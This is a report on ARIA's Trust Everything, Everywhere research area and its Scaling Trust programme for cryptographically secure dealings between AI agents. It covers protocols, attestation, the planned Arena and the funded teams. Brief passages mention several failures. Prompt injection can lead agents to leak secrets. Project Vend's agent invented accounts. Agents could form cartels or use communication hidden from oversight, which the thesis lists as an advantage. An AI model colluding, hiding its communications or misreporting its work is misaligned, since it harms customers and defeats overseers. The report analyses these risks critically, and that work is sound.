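# ARIA's Trust Everything, Everywhere: public research funding for cryptographic trust between people, machines and AI agents

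## What is Trust Everything, Everywhere, and what does it argue?

Trust Everything, Everywhere is a research area of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA opened it in July 2025, based on the idea that the cryptography protecting dealings on the internet should have counterparts for dealings in the physical world, such as ordering a medicine from a bioprinter or hiring a robotic laboratory. Since August 2026 the area has also covered how people, machines and AI agents (AI systems that act towards a goal on someone's behalf) can rely on one another. Its two funding programmes are Scaling Trust, which is about AI agents that deal with each other, and Safeguarded AI, which is about machine-checked proofs that software and other critical systems behave as intended.

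ARIA launched in 2023 and was inspired by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). It plans its work in "opportunity spaces", broad areas that each begin with a short public document. According to ARIA's *How we work*, a space must matter greatly to society, have had too little research for its potential, and be ripe for new people or resources to change what is possible. A programme director, appointed for a limited term, defines the space, then builds programmes within it and chooses their projects. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* sets a programme's total funding at £10m to £100m and offers up to £500,000 for an "opportunity seed", a smaller grant for exploratory work outside the programmes. In its public description of itself, ARIA says it expects many of these efforts to miss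 their targets. The founding document of a space is therefore a bet, and partly an advertisement for applicants, rather than a research finding.

Alex Obadia, who opened this space and has a large say in it, co-founded Flashbots, a company that works on a weakness in Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Pending trades are often visible before they enter the ledger, and whoever assembles the next batch decides which trades go in and in what order. Somebody who spots a large purchase coming can buy first, let the purchase push the price up, and sell straight afterwards at the buyer's expense. All of this can happen with valid signatures and every participant following the rules. Traders call the profit maximal extractable value, or MEV. Competition for MEV clogged the network with bids and threatened to concentrate control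 among the few operators best at capturing it. Flashbots built auctions in which traders bid for position, which opened the practice to more people without abolishing it. On its *Scaling Trust* page, ARIA credits the company's research with sparking an MEV industry and mentions Obadia's interest in quantum cryptography.

### The argument of 2025

Obadia was the only author of ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, a brief document published on 11 July 2025 with a reading list of 55 works. He observes that software increasingly acts on physical things, and he calls such dealings cyber-physical. Each one carries a "trust overhead", which is the time, money and doubt involved in making sure the other side delivers. If the overhead is high enough, the deal never happens. Encryption and digital signatures keep it low online, but they do not extend to physical objects.

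Suppose a researcher sends an order to an automated laboratory and gets back a signed file of results. The researcher can easily confirm from the signature that the file was signed with the laboratory's key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the laboratory ran the experiment, or ran it on the right sample at the right temperature.

Obadia credits digital trust tools with enabling a digital economy of £24 trillion and expects cyber-physical markets worth trillions of pounds, but he does not estimate how much the gap costs. Card refunds, seller ratings and courts, as well as cryptography, made it safer to buy from strangers online. Physical trade has older equivalents in inspectors, accreditation and insurance, and a researcher can already send samples to an accredited laboratory. New tools would have to cost less than these arrangements, which seems most likely for small, one-off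 orders between strangers, where an inspection would cost more than the job.

Obadia proposes formal security reasoning as the remedy. The designer of a system writes down what an attacker can do and what the attacker must never achieve, then proves that the attacker can succeed only if a stated assumption is false. On the internet, the assumption is usually computational, for instance that no feasible computer can factor a very large number. Obadia wants to replace such assumptions with facts of nature, and his examples vary a good deal in strength.

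One is quantum key distribution, which relies on the no-cloning theorem, which states that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two people exchange a secret key as single photons. An eavesdropper cannot keep copies, and measuring the photons disturbs them, so the two can detect the intrusion by comparing a sample of their results. The security proof assumes ideal equipment, but real detectors can behave differently. In 2010 researchers used bright light to take control of the detectors in commercial systems, which let an eavesdropper learn the key without violating the theorem or leaving a trace.

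Another example hides a message in a strand of DNA among many decoys, so that an attacker without the right information must sequence the whole mixture. This protection depends on sequencing being expensive, but the price of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, which makes the method poorly suited to long-term secrets. The remaining example, a "fingerprint" from the accidental flaws in a silicon chip, is the most mature, and manufacturers already sell chips that use it.

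Obadia acknowledges the central difficulty, which is that "physical systems are hard to formalise" and the link between the digital and the physical is hard to secure. A proof applies to a model of a system. Engineers design digital circuits to behave like their model, but a vial of reagents or a robot's gripper has noise, wear and continuous variation that any model leaves out. Even a device that works perfectly can give a misleading result. For example, a tamper-proof thermometer can sign an accurate reading while somebody holds an ice pack against it. Obadia lists this difficulty among the reasons the area is under-explored, which is one of ARIA's conditions for a space, but it is also a reason to expect failure.

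Some evidence suggests that the approach can work in part. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, earlier ran a DARPA programme that applied formal methods to vehicle software. The Sociable reports that in a 2017 demonstration, that software stopped a staged cyberattack on an unmanned helicopter in mid-air. The protection covered the helicopter's code, but not the air around it or the accuracy of its sensor readings.

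Obadia's reading list includes a protocol by Glaser and colleagues for checking nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, and the host country wants to keep the design secret. The host secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's neutron image, and the inspector picks at random which set goes behind which object. Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead fill in the negative exactly and leave a uniform count, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector learns that the objects match but nothing about the design, provided that at least one of them is a warhead the inspector already has reason to believe is genuine. Formal reasoning can therefore extend to a physical measurement, if people set up that measurement very carefully.

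Obadia's last belief is far more ambitious. He expects AI systems to write custom security protocols (fixed sequences of messages and checks) on demand, "for any given cyber-physical interaction". He believes new infrastructure "will allow" this, but his supporting observation is only that AI "could" do it. The idea is attractive because few experts can design protocols and their time is expensive.

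But protocols can have flaws that experts miss. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a short protocol for two parties to identify each other over a network. Gavin Lowe showed only in 1995 that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate someone else. People gain confidence in standard protocols through years of public attack, which a protocol written for a single deal would never get. Each protocol could instead come with a machine-checked proof, so that nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it. Someone would still have to state correctly what the proof should establish, and for a physical deal that requires formalising physical systems, so the third belief depends on progress with the second.

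A figure in ARIA's document shows what might follow, from "quantum money" to secure communication between brains. Many entries carry a question mark, and one group of building blocks consists only of question marks. The entries closest to existing technology are digital, and several concern AI: chatbots that do not leak, verifiable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and "agentic commerce". Scaling Trust, the first programme from the space, belongs with these entries.

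### The cryptographic and hardware tools

Obadia argues that the time is right partly because of "programmable cryptography", a set of methods that do more than encrypt and sign messages. They allow general computation on private data, or proof that a computation was done correctly. Three of these methods recur throughout the space, along with two kinds of hardware.

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic example from Claus Schnorr, everyone knows a number g and a number y = g^x, in a form of arithmetic where nobody has a feasible way to recover x from y. The prover wants to show that she knows x without disclosing it.

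1. She picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge c.
3. She sends s = r + cx, with the sum wrapping round at a fixed large number.
4. The checker tests whether g^s = t · y^c.

The two sides agree if she used the real x, because g^(r + cx) = g^r · (g^x)^c. Anyone who could answer two different challenges, c and c′, for the same t could work out x as (s − s′)/(c − c′), so anyone who can reliably answer must know x. The random r masks x in the reply. An honest checker could have produced a convincing record alone, by choosing s and c first and calculating t to fit, so the record can't contain any information about x. Newer systems prove statements about whole programs, such as "this program, run on an input I will not show you, gave this output". Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than running the program.

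**Multi-party computation** lets several parties compute a joint result from inputs they keep secret from each other. For example, suppose three hospitals want the total number of patients with a rare disease. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it (again with wrap-around), keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no hospital has seen another's number. If two hospitals share their numbers with each other, they can subtract them from the total to find the third's. No protocol for computing the total can prevent this leak, because it comes from the total itself. The method also doesn't stop a hospital from entering a false number.

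**Fully homomorphic encryption** lets one party do all the computing on data it cannot read. Anyone can use the encrypted forms of a and b to produce the encrypted forms of a + b and a × b without the key. Because additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any circuit, a server can in principle run any program on a customer's encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. This is slow, often by a factor of thousands or more compared with computing on unencrypted data. The encryption also doesn't prove that the server ran the right program, so designers may add a zero-knowledge proof.

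**Secure hardware** uses chips built to keep secrets and to protect a running program from whoever controls the machine, including the owner of the data centre. Programs run at close to normal speed, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

A **physically unclonable function** is the chip fingerprint from Obadia's list. No two chips are exactly alike, and even two wires built to the same design differ slightly in how fast they carry a signal. A circuit can compare many such pairs and turn the results into a pattern of ones and zeros that the manufacturer itself cannot reproduce in another chip. The maker records how the chip responds to a set of challenges, and a later check repeats one of them and compares the responses. Heat and age change some of the bits, so the system needs error correction. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to predict the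 responses of some designs after seeing enough of them. A chip can also derive a secret key from its fingerprint each time it starts, so there is no stored key to steal.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware that identifies the software running on it. For example, a company might want to send confidential records to a program on a rented server.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip, or lets the chip derive one, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
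2. When the server loads the program, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the program changes.
3. The company sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the hash together with that number, which prevents the server's owner from replaying an old statement.
4. The company checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the hash with that of the program it expected. If all of them match, it sends the records over a channel that only the attested program can decrypt.

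The company now has good evidence of which program started on a genuine chip, but no evidence that the program is any good. A program with a security hole still has a valid hash, and an attacker who exploits the hole after the program loads leaves the hash unchanged. If the program is an AI agent, attestation can identify its code and weights but can't show whether it will bargain honestly. The inputs may also be false, as with the thermometer and the ice pack.

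Everything also depends on the signing key staying in the chip. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors. An attacker with a stolen key can sign statements about software that no secure chip is running. *Can we trust everything without trusting anyone?*, a post that grew out of a workshop ARIA held for the space in October 2025, argues that a hardware flaw usually voids the assurances of the software above it. Outsiders can rarely look for such flaws, because most chip designs are secret. The post suggests open hardware as a remedy. Fully open chips are roughly 20 years behind closed ones, but projects such as OpenTitan already publish a chip's logic for outsiders to inspect, while the factory's own layout stays private.

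### The version of 2026

ARIA replaced the founding document on 3 August 2026. *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (Obadia and Ammann, 2026) argues that trust "is becoming the bottleneck to collective flourishing" and proposes scientific, technological and institutional building blocks that let humans and machines thrive together. Nora Ammann is a former programme director of Safeguarded AI, which is now in the same space.

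This abstract is much shorter and more general than the 2025 version. It omits bioprinters, robotic laboratories, formal security reasoning and trillion-pound markets, and adds institutions. But its two sentences are consistent with all the old beliefs, and ARIA was still seeking proposals for the physical agenda that summer. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* (2026), a call for proposals that closed a week before the new version appeared, suggested coatings whose disturbed quantum states would reveal a break-in, and security delays based on the time a molecule takes to fold. It excluded proposals that fitted squarely within Scaling Trust's work on agents. ARIA planned to make the awards by 1 October, so it expected to fund physical research well after the abstract changed.

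The new language comes at least partly from a reorganisation in which ARIA was merging 14 opportunity spaces into seven. Trust Everything, Everywhere absorbed two others, Mathematics for Safe AI and Nicole Wheeler's Collective Flourishing. In *Collective Flourishing*, Wheeler (2025) argues that the world has more resources and technology than ever, but that "systemic fog and friction" keep people from seeing and steering towards the future they want, and that they need better tools for deliberating together. ARIA states that her space's full remit continues inside the merged one.

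Wheeler's diagnosis does not quite fit the new heading. People can trust one another completely and still be unable to foresee the effects of a decision or agree on what they want. Calling trust *the* bottleneck implies that increasing trust would help more than any other change, and her argument does not support that. The 2025 claim was narrower and easier to check, since an engineer can build a sensor meant to be tamper-proof and invite people to try to fool it.

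ARIA goes further in its description of the merged space, which The Sociable quotes. It suggests that many hard trade-offs, including the one between security and freedom, come from limits in today's technology and institutions, and that the right building blocks could remove them. The three hospitals are a fair example, because a method for adding up numbers without revealing them lets the hospitals share statistics and preserve privacy. But other trade-offs are conflicts between people who want different things. End-to-end encryption gave the public private messaging, and governments have argued ever since about whether the police should be able to read the messages.

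## How is Scaling Trust meant to let AI agents deal with each other securely?

Scaling Trust is for AI agents that act for different people and have no particular reason to trust one another. Obadia directs the programme, and his technical adviser is Nicola Greco, who, according to ARIA, led a team at Protocol Labs that pioneered zero-knowledge proofs in working systems. They wrote the programme's thesis, which ARIA first published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026.

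Obadia and Greco start from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that using a market has costs of its own, because somebody has to find a partner, agree terms and make sure the other side keeps to them. They expect agents to do this so cheaply that deals nobody bothers with today become worthwhile. In one of their examples, borrowed from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents a small fee for polluting their street. Drafting a contract isn't worthwhile for 2p of pollution, so today a council either closes the street to vehicles or lets them through for nothing.

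Easier negotiation would not settle everything in that street. The residents can charge the van a fee only if they have a right to clean air, and the agents can't decide that between themselves. People also have reasons to bluff. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The same problem arises when an agent relies on a figure its owner typed in. Agents could still make talking and checking much easier, but some good deals would fail.

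### Can agents coordinate without being aligned?

According to the thesis, agents can deal on people's behalf only if they are aligned with their users' preferences, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with agents whose goals conflict with theirs. Obadia and Greco leave alignment and intelligence to the AI industry. They believe they can "decouple" coordination from both and make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

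The idea behind this is sound, because cryptographers routinely design for participants who cheat. If a patient's agent proves one fact about a medical record in zero knowledge, the other agent learns only that fact, even if it tries to get the rest.

But this protects the patient only from the other side's agent. The patient's own agent holds the whole record, and if it misunderstands the patient or pursues some other goal, it can prove the wrong fact or simply send the file. A gullible agent is nearly as bad, since it can run the protocol flawlessly and then give away the same secret in the accompanying chat. Attackers already exploit this weakness through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read.

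Engineers can contain some of the damage by taking decisions away from the agent. A digital wallet that refuses payments above £50 caps each loss whatever the agent does, although it won't prevent an unwise £49 purchase. So engineers can separate coordination from alignment reasonably well between strangers' agents, but not between an agent and its owner. ARIA partly acknowledged this in the first version of the thesis, which left the broader alignment problem to others, including Safeguarded AI. ARIA later told applicants that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage.

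### From a vague wish to a protocol

Obadia and Greco divide an agent's work into four components and define each by its inputs and outputs. Suppose a patient wants to help with a drug study without handing over a medical record.

1. Requirement gathering turns a vague wish into a security policy. The patient asks the agent to help but to keep the record private. After a few questions, the agent writes down that the study may learn whether the patient took the drug for over a year, and nothing else.
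2. Negotiation turns the two sides' policies into a shared one. The study needs more than the patient's word, so the agents settle on a yes-or-no answer backed by the clinic's signature.
3. The security reasoner turns the shared policy into a protocol, in this case a zero-knowledge proof about the signed record.
4. The report component turns the log of what happened into a short, convincing statement. The patient receives evidence that the study got one "yes" and no other data.

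The security reasoner might work in stages. It would first describe an ideal version of the deal, in which a perfectly trustworthy go-between reads the record and announces the answer. Then it would look for cryptography that gives the same result without the go-between, prove that nothing extra leaks, and write the code. Cryptographers have long worked this way because it separates the goal from the means of achieving it.

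The later components don't correct a mistake made in the first. If the agent never asked whether the study could pass the answer to an insurer, the policy will be incomplete even if the proof is perfect. Obadia and Greco nevertheless expect to concentrate on negotiation and the security reasoner.

When an agent negotiates, the other side can use any message to try to manipulate it. Restricting messages to fixed fields such as price and date would make manipulation harder, but the agents could then make only the deals that the format's designers had foreseen. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an exploratory ARIA-funded project on whether agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts.

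### How capable are the agents already?

Obadia and Greco grade the security reasoner on four levels:

- Level 1, Security Assistant, helps a person who makes the decisions.
- Level 2, Security Orchestrator, plans and carries out a job using known protocols and approved tools.
- Level 3, Security Engineer, designs and builds complex protocols on the spot.
- Level 4, Security Researcher, discovers new cryptographic methods and new classes of vulnerability.

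In November 2025 they placed AI at Level 1 and chose to work towards Levels 2 and 4. They considered Level 2 "relatively doable" and thought Level 4 would probably need radically new approaches. The February version keeps the levels but doesn't place current AI on them.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models for Level 2 work. *Protocol Agent* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models can use cryptography in everyday dealings. Further training on examples raised one DeepSeek model's overall score from 0.473 to 0.693 and one Qwen model's from 0.390 to 0.676. These gains are large, but an average score is a poor measure of security because an attacker can look for the cases an agent gets wrong.

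In September 2026, the agency told applicants in a call reproduced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* that agents "still can't securely coordinate with each other". Level 2 may prove harder than Obadia and Greco expected, because it requires reliability. A Level 2 agent has to choose the right settings and keep its secrets in every live negotiation, whereas a Level 4 system could fail many times before it found a new flaw, with experts checking its work.

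Success at Level 4 would create a problem for ARIA's publishing policy. ARIA plans to make work open by default after 60 days, with embargoes for vulnerabilities and limits where safety requires them. An embargo works less well for a Level 4 agent than for a single flaw. Somebody can fix the flaw before the details come out, but anyone who downloaded the agent could use it to find more flaws.

### What agents could do that people can't

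Obadia and Greco are especially interested in deals that people cannot make at all, and they call the abilities that would make such deals possible "AI advantage". One of these abilities is black-box access, which means testing how another agent responds without seeing its code. Before dealing with a seller's agent, a buyer could test a copy of it a thousand times, starting fresh each time, which wouldn't be possible with a human negotiator because they would remember the first interview.

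Another is white-box access, or reading the other agent's code. A simple example from game theory shows why this matters. Two firms would both do well if they were honest with each other, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Each firm hands its decision to a program with the rule "be honest if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". Both programs are then honest, and a firm that secretly rewrites its program gets cheated in return. With attestation, the firms need only compare hashes to check that their programs match. But the arrangement is brittle, because real agents have different models, instructions and private data, so they would rarely match, and nobody can tell from a large model's weights how it will behave in every situation.

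Credible commitments let an agent bind itself to a future action in a way that others can check. Obadia and Greco give the example of verifiable forgetting, in which a borrower shows a lender a financial history and can then verify that the data has been erased. This would also help somebody selling a secret, since a buyer can't judge the secret without seeing it and has no need to pay once they have. The buyer's agent could inspect the secret inside secure hardware that erases everything if the deal falls through.

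The borrower can't be certain that no other copy of the data exists. Copying an ordinary file leaves no trace on the original, so cryptography alone can't rule out a copy. The borrower has to trust that the data never left the hardware, which can have flaws. The lender's decision also reveals something about the history, even after the erasure.

ARIA's original plan left out commitment devices and identity for agents, both of which these deals rely on. In November 2025 ARIA listed them among the problems it did not expect to fund, and it intended to look to outside partners for them. Without some form of identity, an agent that breaks a commitment can come back under another name.

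### A worked example

One game in the thesis shows how ARIA might measure this. Two agents each hold a private list of strings. They earn points for finding the strings that appear on both lists and lose points if either learns anything else. Nobody tells them to use cryptography, so the game also tests whether they realise it would help.

The lists and scores in this example are illustrative. Agent A holds *cedar*, *maple*, *otter* and *plum*. Agent B holds *maple*, *plum*, *raven*, *slate* and *tulip*. They share two strings, and the other five should stay private. Utility is the fraction of the shared strings that the agents find, and security is the fraction of the other five that stay private.

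| What the agents do | Utility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to exchange anything | 0 | 1 |
| A sends its list and B replies with the matches | 1 | 0.6 |
| They swap hashes, and each looks up the other's | 1 | 0 |
| They use private set intersection | 1 | 1 |

When A sends its list, B sees *cedar* and *otter*, so three of the five strings stay private. If the agents swap hashes instead, neither can run a hash backwards, but the strings are ordinary words, so either agent can hash a whole dictionary in moments and look for matches.

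Private set intersection avoids this with the same kind of arithmetic as Schnorr's proof:

1. Both agents turn their strings into numbers by a public rule. A picks a secret number a, and B picks a secret number b.
2. A raises each of its numbers to the power a and sends the results. B raises those to the power b and returns them in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power b, shuffles the results and sends them. A raises those to the power a.
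4. A compares the two sets of results and tells B which strings match.

A shared string gives the same result whichever exponent is applied first, because (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a, and the rest look random. B can no longer use a dictionary to guess A's strings, since B can't work out what A would have sent for a guessed word without knowing a.

Under the strict rule, even this version would lose points, because each agent learns the length of the other's list. The agents can fix this by padding both lists to an agreed length with random dummies. Cheating on the inputs is harder to prevent. If B suspects that A holds *otter*, it can add *otter* to its own list and see whether it matches. In a competition, the organisers hand out the lists and can penalise an agent that adds to them, but outside a competition, often nobody knows an agent's true list. A good score could therefore overstate how safe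 the agent would be in practice.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), the call for a partner to build the Arena, proposes charting utility and security separately because an agent that never interacts is perfectly secure but useless, while most of today's agent systems are useful but insecure. Any overall ranking still has to weigh one against the other. In the example, a plain average gives 0.5 to the silent pair and 0.8 to the pair that leaked two strings. That seems fair for trees and animals, but not for patients' names. ARIA expects to refine the scoring with contestants, and plans to also track cost and how well an agent does across different challenges.

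### The Arena

The Arena is one of three tracks. The others pay for open-source tools and fundamental research, and ARIA wants each track to inform the others. Suppose that attackers in the Arena repeatedly persuade agents to reveal their secrets. Theorists could ask whether any filter on ordinary conversation can prevent this. If they proved that none can, toolmakers would switch from filters to fixed message formats, and the attackers would then try to break those.

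ARIA now describes the Arena as a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA has released an initial specification for comment.

Three organisations are building the site with ARIA: Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses; BT6, a hacker group that specialises in breaking AI systems; and Amodo Design, an engineering company that makes scientific equipment. Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which an AI agent ran a real vending machine. Obadia and Greco use the experiment as a model for such challenges. The agent resisted unsafe requests, but it also invented accounts, mispriced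 goods and gave too many discounts.

In March 2026 ARIA scheduled a first public version of the Arena for July to September and a full launch in October. It now expects the Arena to go live in early 2027. Some of the delay may be because the design has grown since March, when ARIA planned to open a digital Arena first, add simulations, and bring in robots and sensors later. The delay matters to the rest of the programme because ARIA told toolmakers that performance in the Arena would be their proof of feasibility. Grants can be as short as three months, so some teams could finish before they have anywhere to test their work.

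A real economy should expose failures that a puzzle about strings never would, but it will be harder to learn from. The organisers can't rerun a market many times, as they can the string game with new lists, to see whether the most profitable agent was skilful or lucky. A season in which nobody reports a serious weakness won't prove that the agents are secure either, because someone who finds one in widely used agents might make more money exploiting it elsewhere than claiming a prize.

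### Risks and safeguards

Obadia and Greco are open about the risks, and their plans address some much better than others. They deal best with leaks of private information from early agents, because red teams, bounties and a registry of incidents are all good ways to find leaks before the public depends on the tools.

Surveillance is a harder problem because tools that make the physical world easier to verify also make it easier to watch. A sensor that can prove a parcel arrived can also prove who came to the door. ARIA plans to ban uses that could lead to surveillance, forbid inferences from biometric data in the Arena and account for the loss of privacy from using human data. It can enforce these rules on its own contestants, but it will have little control over how others use the open-source tools once they are public.

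The thesis promises computing credits, hardware kits and grants for smaller teams, although ARIA has since said that the Arena does not aim to guarantee fairness across computing budgets. Even generous credits would only help people compete, while Obadia and Greco worry more that these abilities will worsen inequality unless everyone can use them, and free software doesn't give a tenant's agent as much computing power as the landlord's.

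They also acknowledge the view that AI should advise people rather than act for them, because highly capable agents could be catastrophic. They reply that agents are coming and need the right infrastructure. That is a good reason to prepare for agents, but it doesn't show whether the programme will speed up their arrival.

The safeguards are weakest against collusion. Obadia and Greco warn in the thesis that agents with cryptographic skills could form cartels against humans, yet they list communication that hides its true nature from oversight among the AI advantages that could create new value. Researchers may need to study that ability to detect it, but the thesis lists it as a benefit. ARIA plans to publish transcripts from the Arena, which would help to catch agents that collude openly. It also intends to set up a Safety Oversight Committee to give independent opinions, rather than vetoes,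 on matters such as rule changes and risky challenges.

The proposed scoring also misses harm to people outside the deal, because it covers only whether an agent completes its task and respects its security policies. Two shopkeeping agents that secretly agreed to charge customers double could do both and score near the top. ARIA could correct this by scoring that harm too.

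## Who has been funded, and with how much?

ARIA has budgeted £49.8m for Scaling Trust. So far it has paid for 14 short discovery projects, chosen nine teams as its first full cohort and brought in three organisations to build the Arena. One of the nine teams, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), has announced a £2.4m grant. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams but not how much each receives, so most of the public figures are planned or maximum amounts.

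### Planned, awarded and spent

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out most of the funding plan. The call opened on 10 February and offered £100,000 to £3m per project. The largest sums were for three "research centres", each meant to anchor a new field in the UK.

| Part of the programme | Plan | So far |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery projects | Up to £20,000 each | 14 projects, costing at most £280,000 |
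| First call: tooling | 4 to 6 teams, £200,000 to £2m each | 7 teams |
| First call: research centres | 3 centres, about £2m to £3m each | See the research teams below |
| First call: other research | 4 to 12 teams, about £100,000 to £300,000 each | 2 research teams in all |
| Building and running the Arena | About £10m over three years | 3 partners at work |
| Arena prizes | £8m | Competition due in early 2027 |
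| Rolling call | About £10m, shared with Safeguarded AI | Open, with quarterly reviews |

Excluding the rolling call, these plans add up to between £25m and £43m, depending on how many teams ARIA chose and how much it gave them. The rest of Scaling Trust's budget has to cover its share of the rolling call, a further call in 2027 to get the tools into use, and extra money for teams that do well.

ARIA can spend less than these figures, because it offered the Arena's builders an initial contract of 12 months, with extensions that depend on performance. It planned to pay their costs in arrears. It also allowed for more than £10m if the builders could justify it. The prize money was to include £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and a £1m grand prize each season. If a season lasts a quarter, as in the original roadmap, £8m would pay for about six seasons. Winners must release their agents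 as open source to collect their prizes.

Actual spending is harder to trace. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists the contracts and grants over £25,000 that the agency signed between April and June. The only one under Scaling Trust is £27,800 for Milky Way Events to help build a community. ARIA had told first-call applicants to sign by 12 June and had wanted work on the Arena to begin in May, so the first-call projects and the Arena work both appear to have started late.

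The same document lists invoices, but ARIA labels most of them only "Research Project". Amodo Design, one of the Arena's builders, received four payments in May and June totalling £605,128. The company also makes scientific equipment, so some or all of that money could have been for another programme. The discovery projects were too small to appear in the document.

### The discovery projects

These ran for up to three months, between December 2025 and February 2026. ARIA asked for reviews of existing knowledge, prototype games for agents, studies of ethics and risk, and community-building events. It ruled out new protocols and hardware, which would have taken longer to do properly.

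ARIA funded a varied group. Larissa Pschetz at the University of Edinburgh worked on trusted molecular memory, Mary Maller of Inversed Tech on digital identity for robots and other embodied AI, and Awais Rashid of Hacktonics on a challenge about securing industrial infrastructure. ARIA had invited studies of whether agents might form cartels, but none of the 14 titles mentions cartels or ethics. That is a missed opportunity, because the Arena's proposed scoring does little about collusion.

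Three of the project leaders, Martin Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro, now lead or co-lead tooling teams. A £20,000 project is a cheap way to see how somebody works before offering them much more money. ARIA opened the first call in February, before the discovery period had ended, so the projects had less time to influence the programme's design.

### The teams ARIA chose

The seven tooling teams are:

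| Project | Lead and institution | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure | Martin Kleppmann, University of Cambridge; Martin Pompéry, SINE Foundation | Let agents prove claims about organisations without showing confidential data |
| Project HAMMER | Davide Crapis, Multiscalar Intelligence | Tools for secure dealings between agents |
| Agentic Security Reasoner | Tariq Elahi, University of Edinburgh | Reason about the security of new protocols between agents |
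| Manufacturing Grounding | Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion, Matta | Supply data from autonomous manufacturing |
| Dovetail | Samuele Marro, Institute for Decentralized AI | Design protocols for agents automatically |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench | Peter Gilbert, RDI Foundation | Build and test agents that audit and verify cryptographic protocols |
| Physical Watermarking | Amanda Prorok, University of Cambridge | Certify how robots behave through marks hidden in their movements |

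Prorok's project is about authenticating a robot's movements, which ordinary signatures can't do because they work on files. In a simple version, the robot adds tiny deviations to its path in a pattern that depends on a secret key, and most observers see only ordinary wobble. Somebody with the key can detect the pattern by comparing it with many movements, which averages out the random noise. This could help confirm which control program is moving the robot, but not that the program is safe.

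ARIA is also starting with two research teams, which approach AI through cryptography and complexity theory. One topic is whether confidentiality can be built into an AI model. Another is "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. For example, a model asked for the largest number that divides both 84 and 30 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A checker can confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no larger number can divide both. The checker doesn't have to trust the model or know how it found the answer. Few questions that come up in a negotiation will have such a simple proof.

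ARIA has funded seven tooling teams, one more than its planned maximum, but only two research teams, far fewer than the seven to 15 it had in mind. A little of the gap comes from how ARIA classifies the teams. It lists CCTI under tooling, although CCTI calls itself a research centre and its £2.4m is above the ceiling for tooling and within the range for a centre. Counting CCTI as research would still give only three research teams. ARIA describes the nine teams as a starting cohort, and its rolling call still mentions three research centres. However, ARIA expects to fund only a "small number" of projects through that call and may make no awards in some quarters.

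The gap is widest on the physical side. ARIA planned a whole centre for security based on physical and biological properties, the subject closest to Obadia's original argument, but it mentions this subject in neither of its descriptions of the first research teams. Physical Watermarking is about robots, and Manufacturing Grounding supplies data. Both are useful, but neither is an obvious replacement for basic research on, say, how to prove that nobody has tampered with a biological sample.

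### Proving a claim without showing the records

CCTI announced its grant on 9 November 2026. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. A candidate supplier's agent claims that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The evidence is in confidential records, and the two firms have never dealt with each other. Today a human auditor would examine the records and vouch for them, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for agents negotiating at scale.

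CCTI wants to tie each piece of data to its source and then combine the data into proofs that don't disclose it. The carbon claim might work like this, with invented numbers:

1. The factory's electricity and gas meters sign their readings for the month, which are 50,000 and 25,000 kilowatt-hours. An inspector signs the number of components the factory made, which is 10,000.
2. The supplier's agent calculates the footprint. If each kilowatt-hour of either fuel causes 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide, the total is 15,000 kg, or 1.5 kg per component.
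3. The agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds correctly signed figures and that they give a footprint below the buyer's limit of 2 kg.
4. The buyer's agent checks the proof using the public keys of the meters and the inspector. It learns that the footprint is below 2 kg, but not how much energy the factory used, how much it made or the exact footprint.

The proof covers only the meters on the list. A diesel generator with no meter would leave no trace, so somebody still has to visit the factory and confirm that the list is complete. If the supplier could sign its own count of components, it could also put down 15,000 and make its footprint appear to fall to 1 kg. An inspector is therefore still needed, but might only have to certify the equipment from time to time. The supplier could then use that equipment to answer every buyer, and most of the savings would probably come from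 this reuse.

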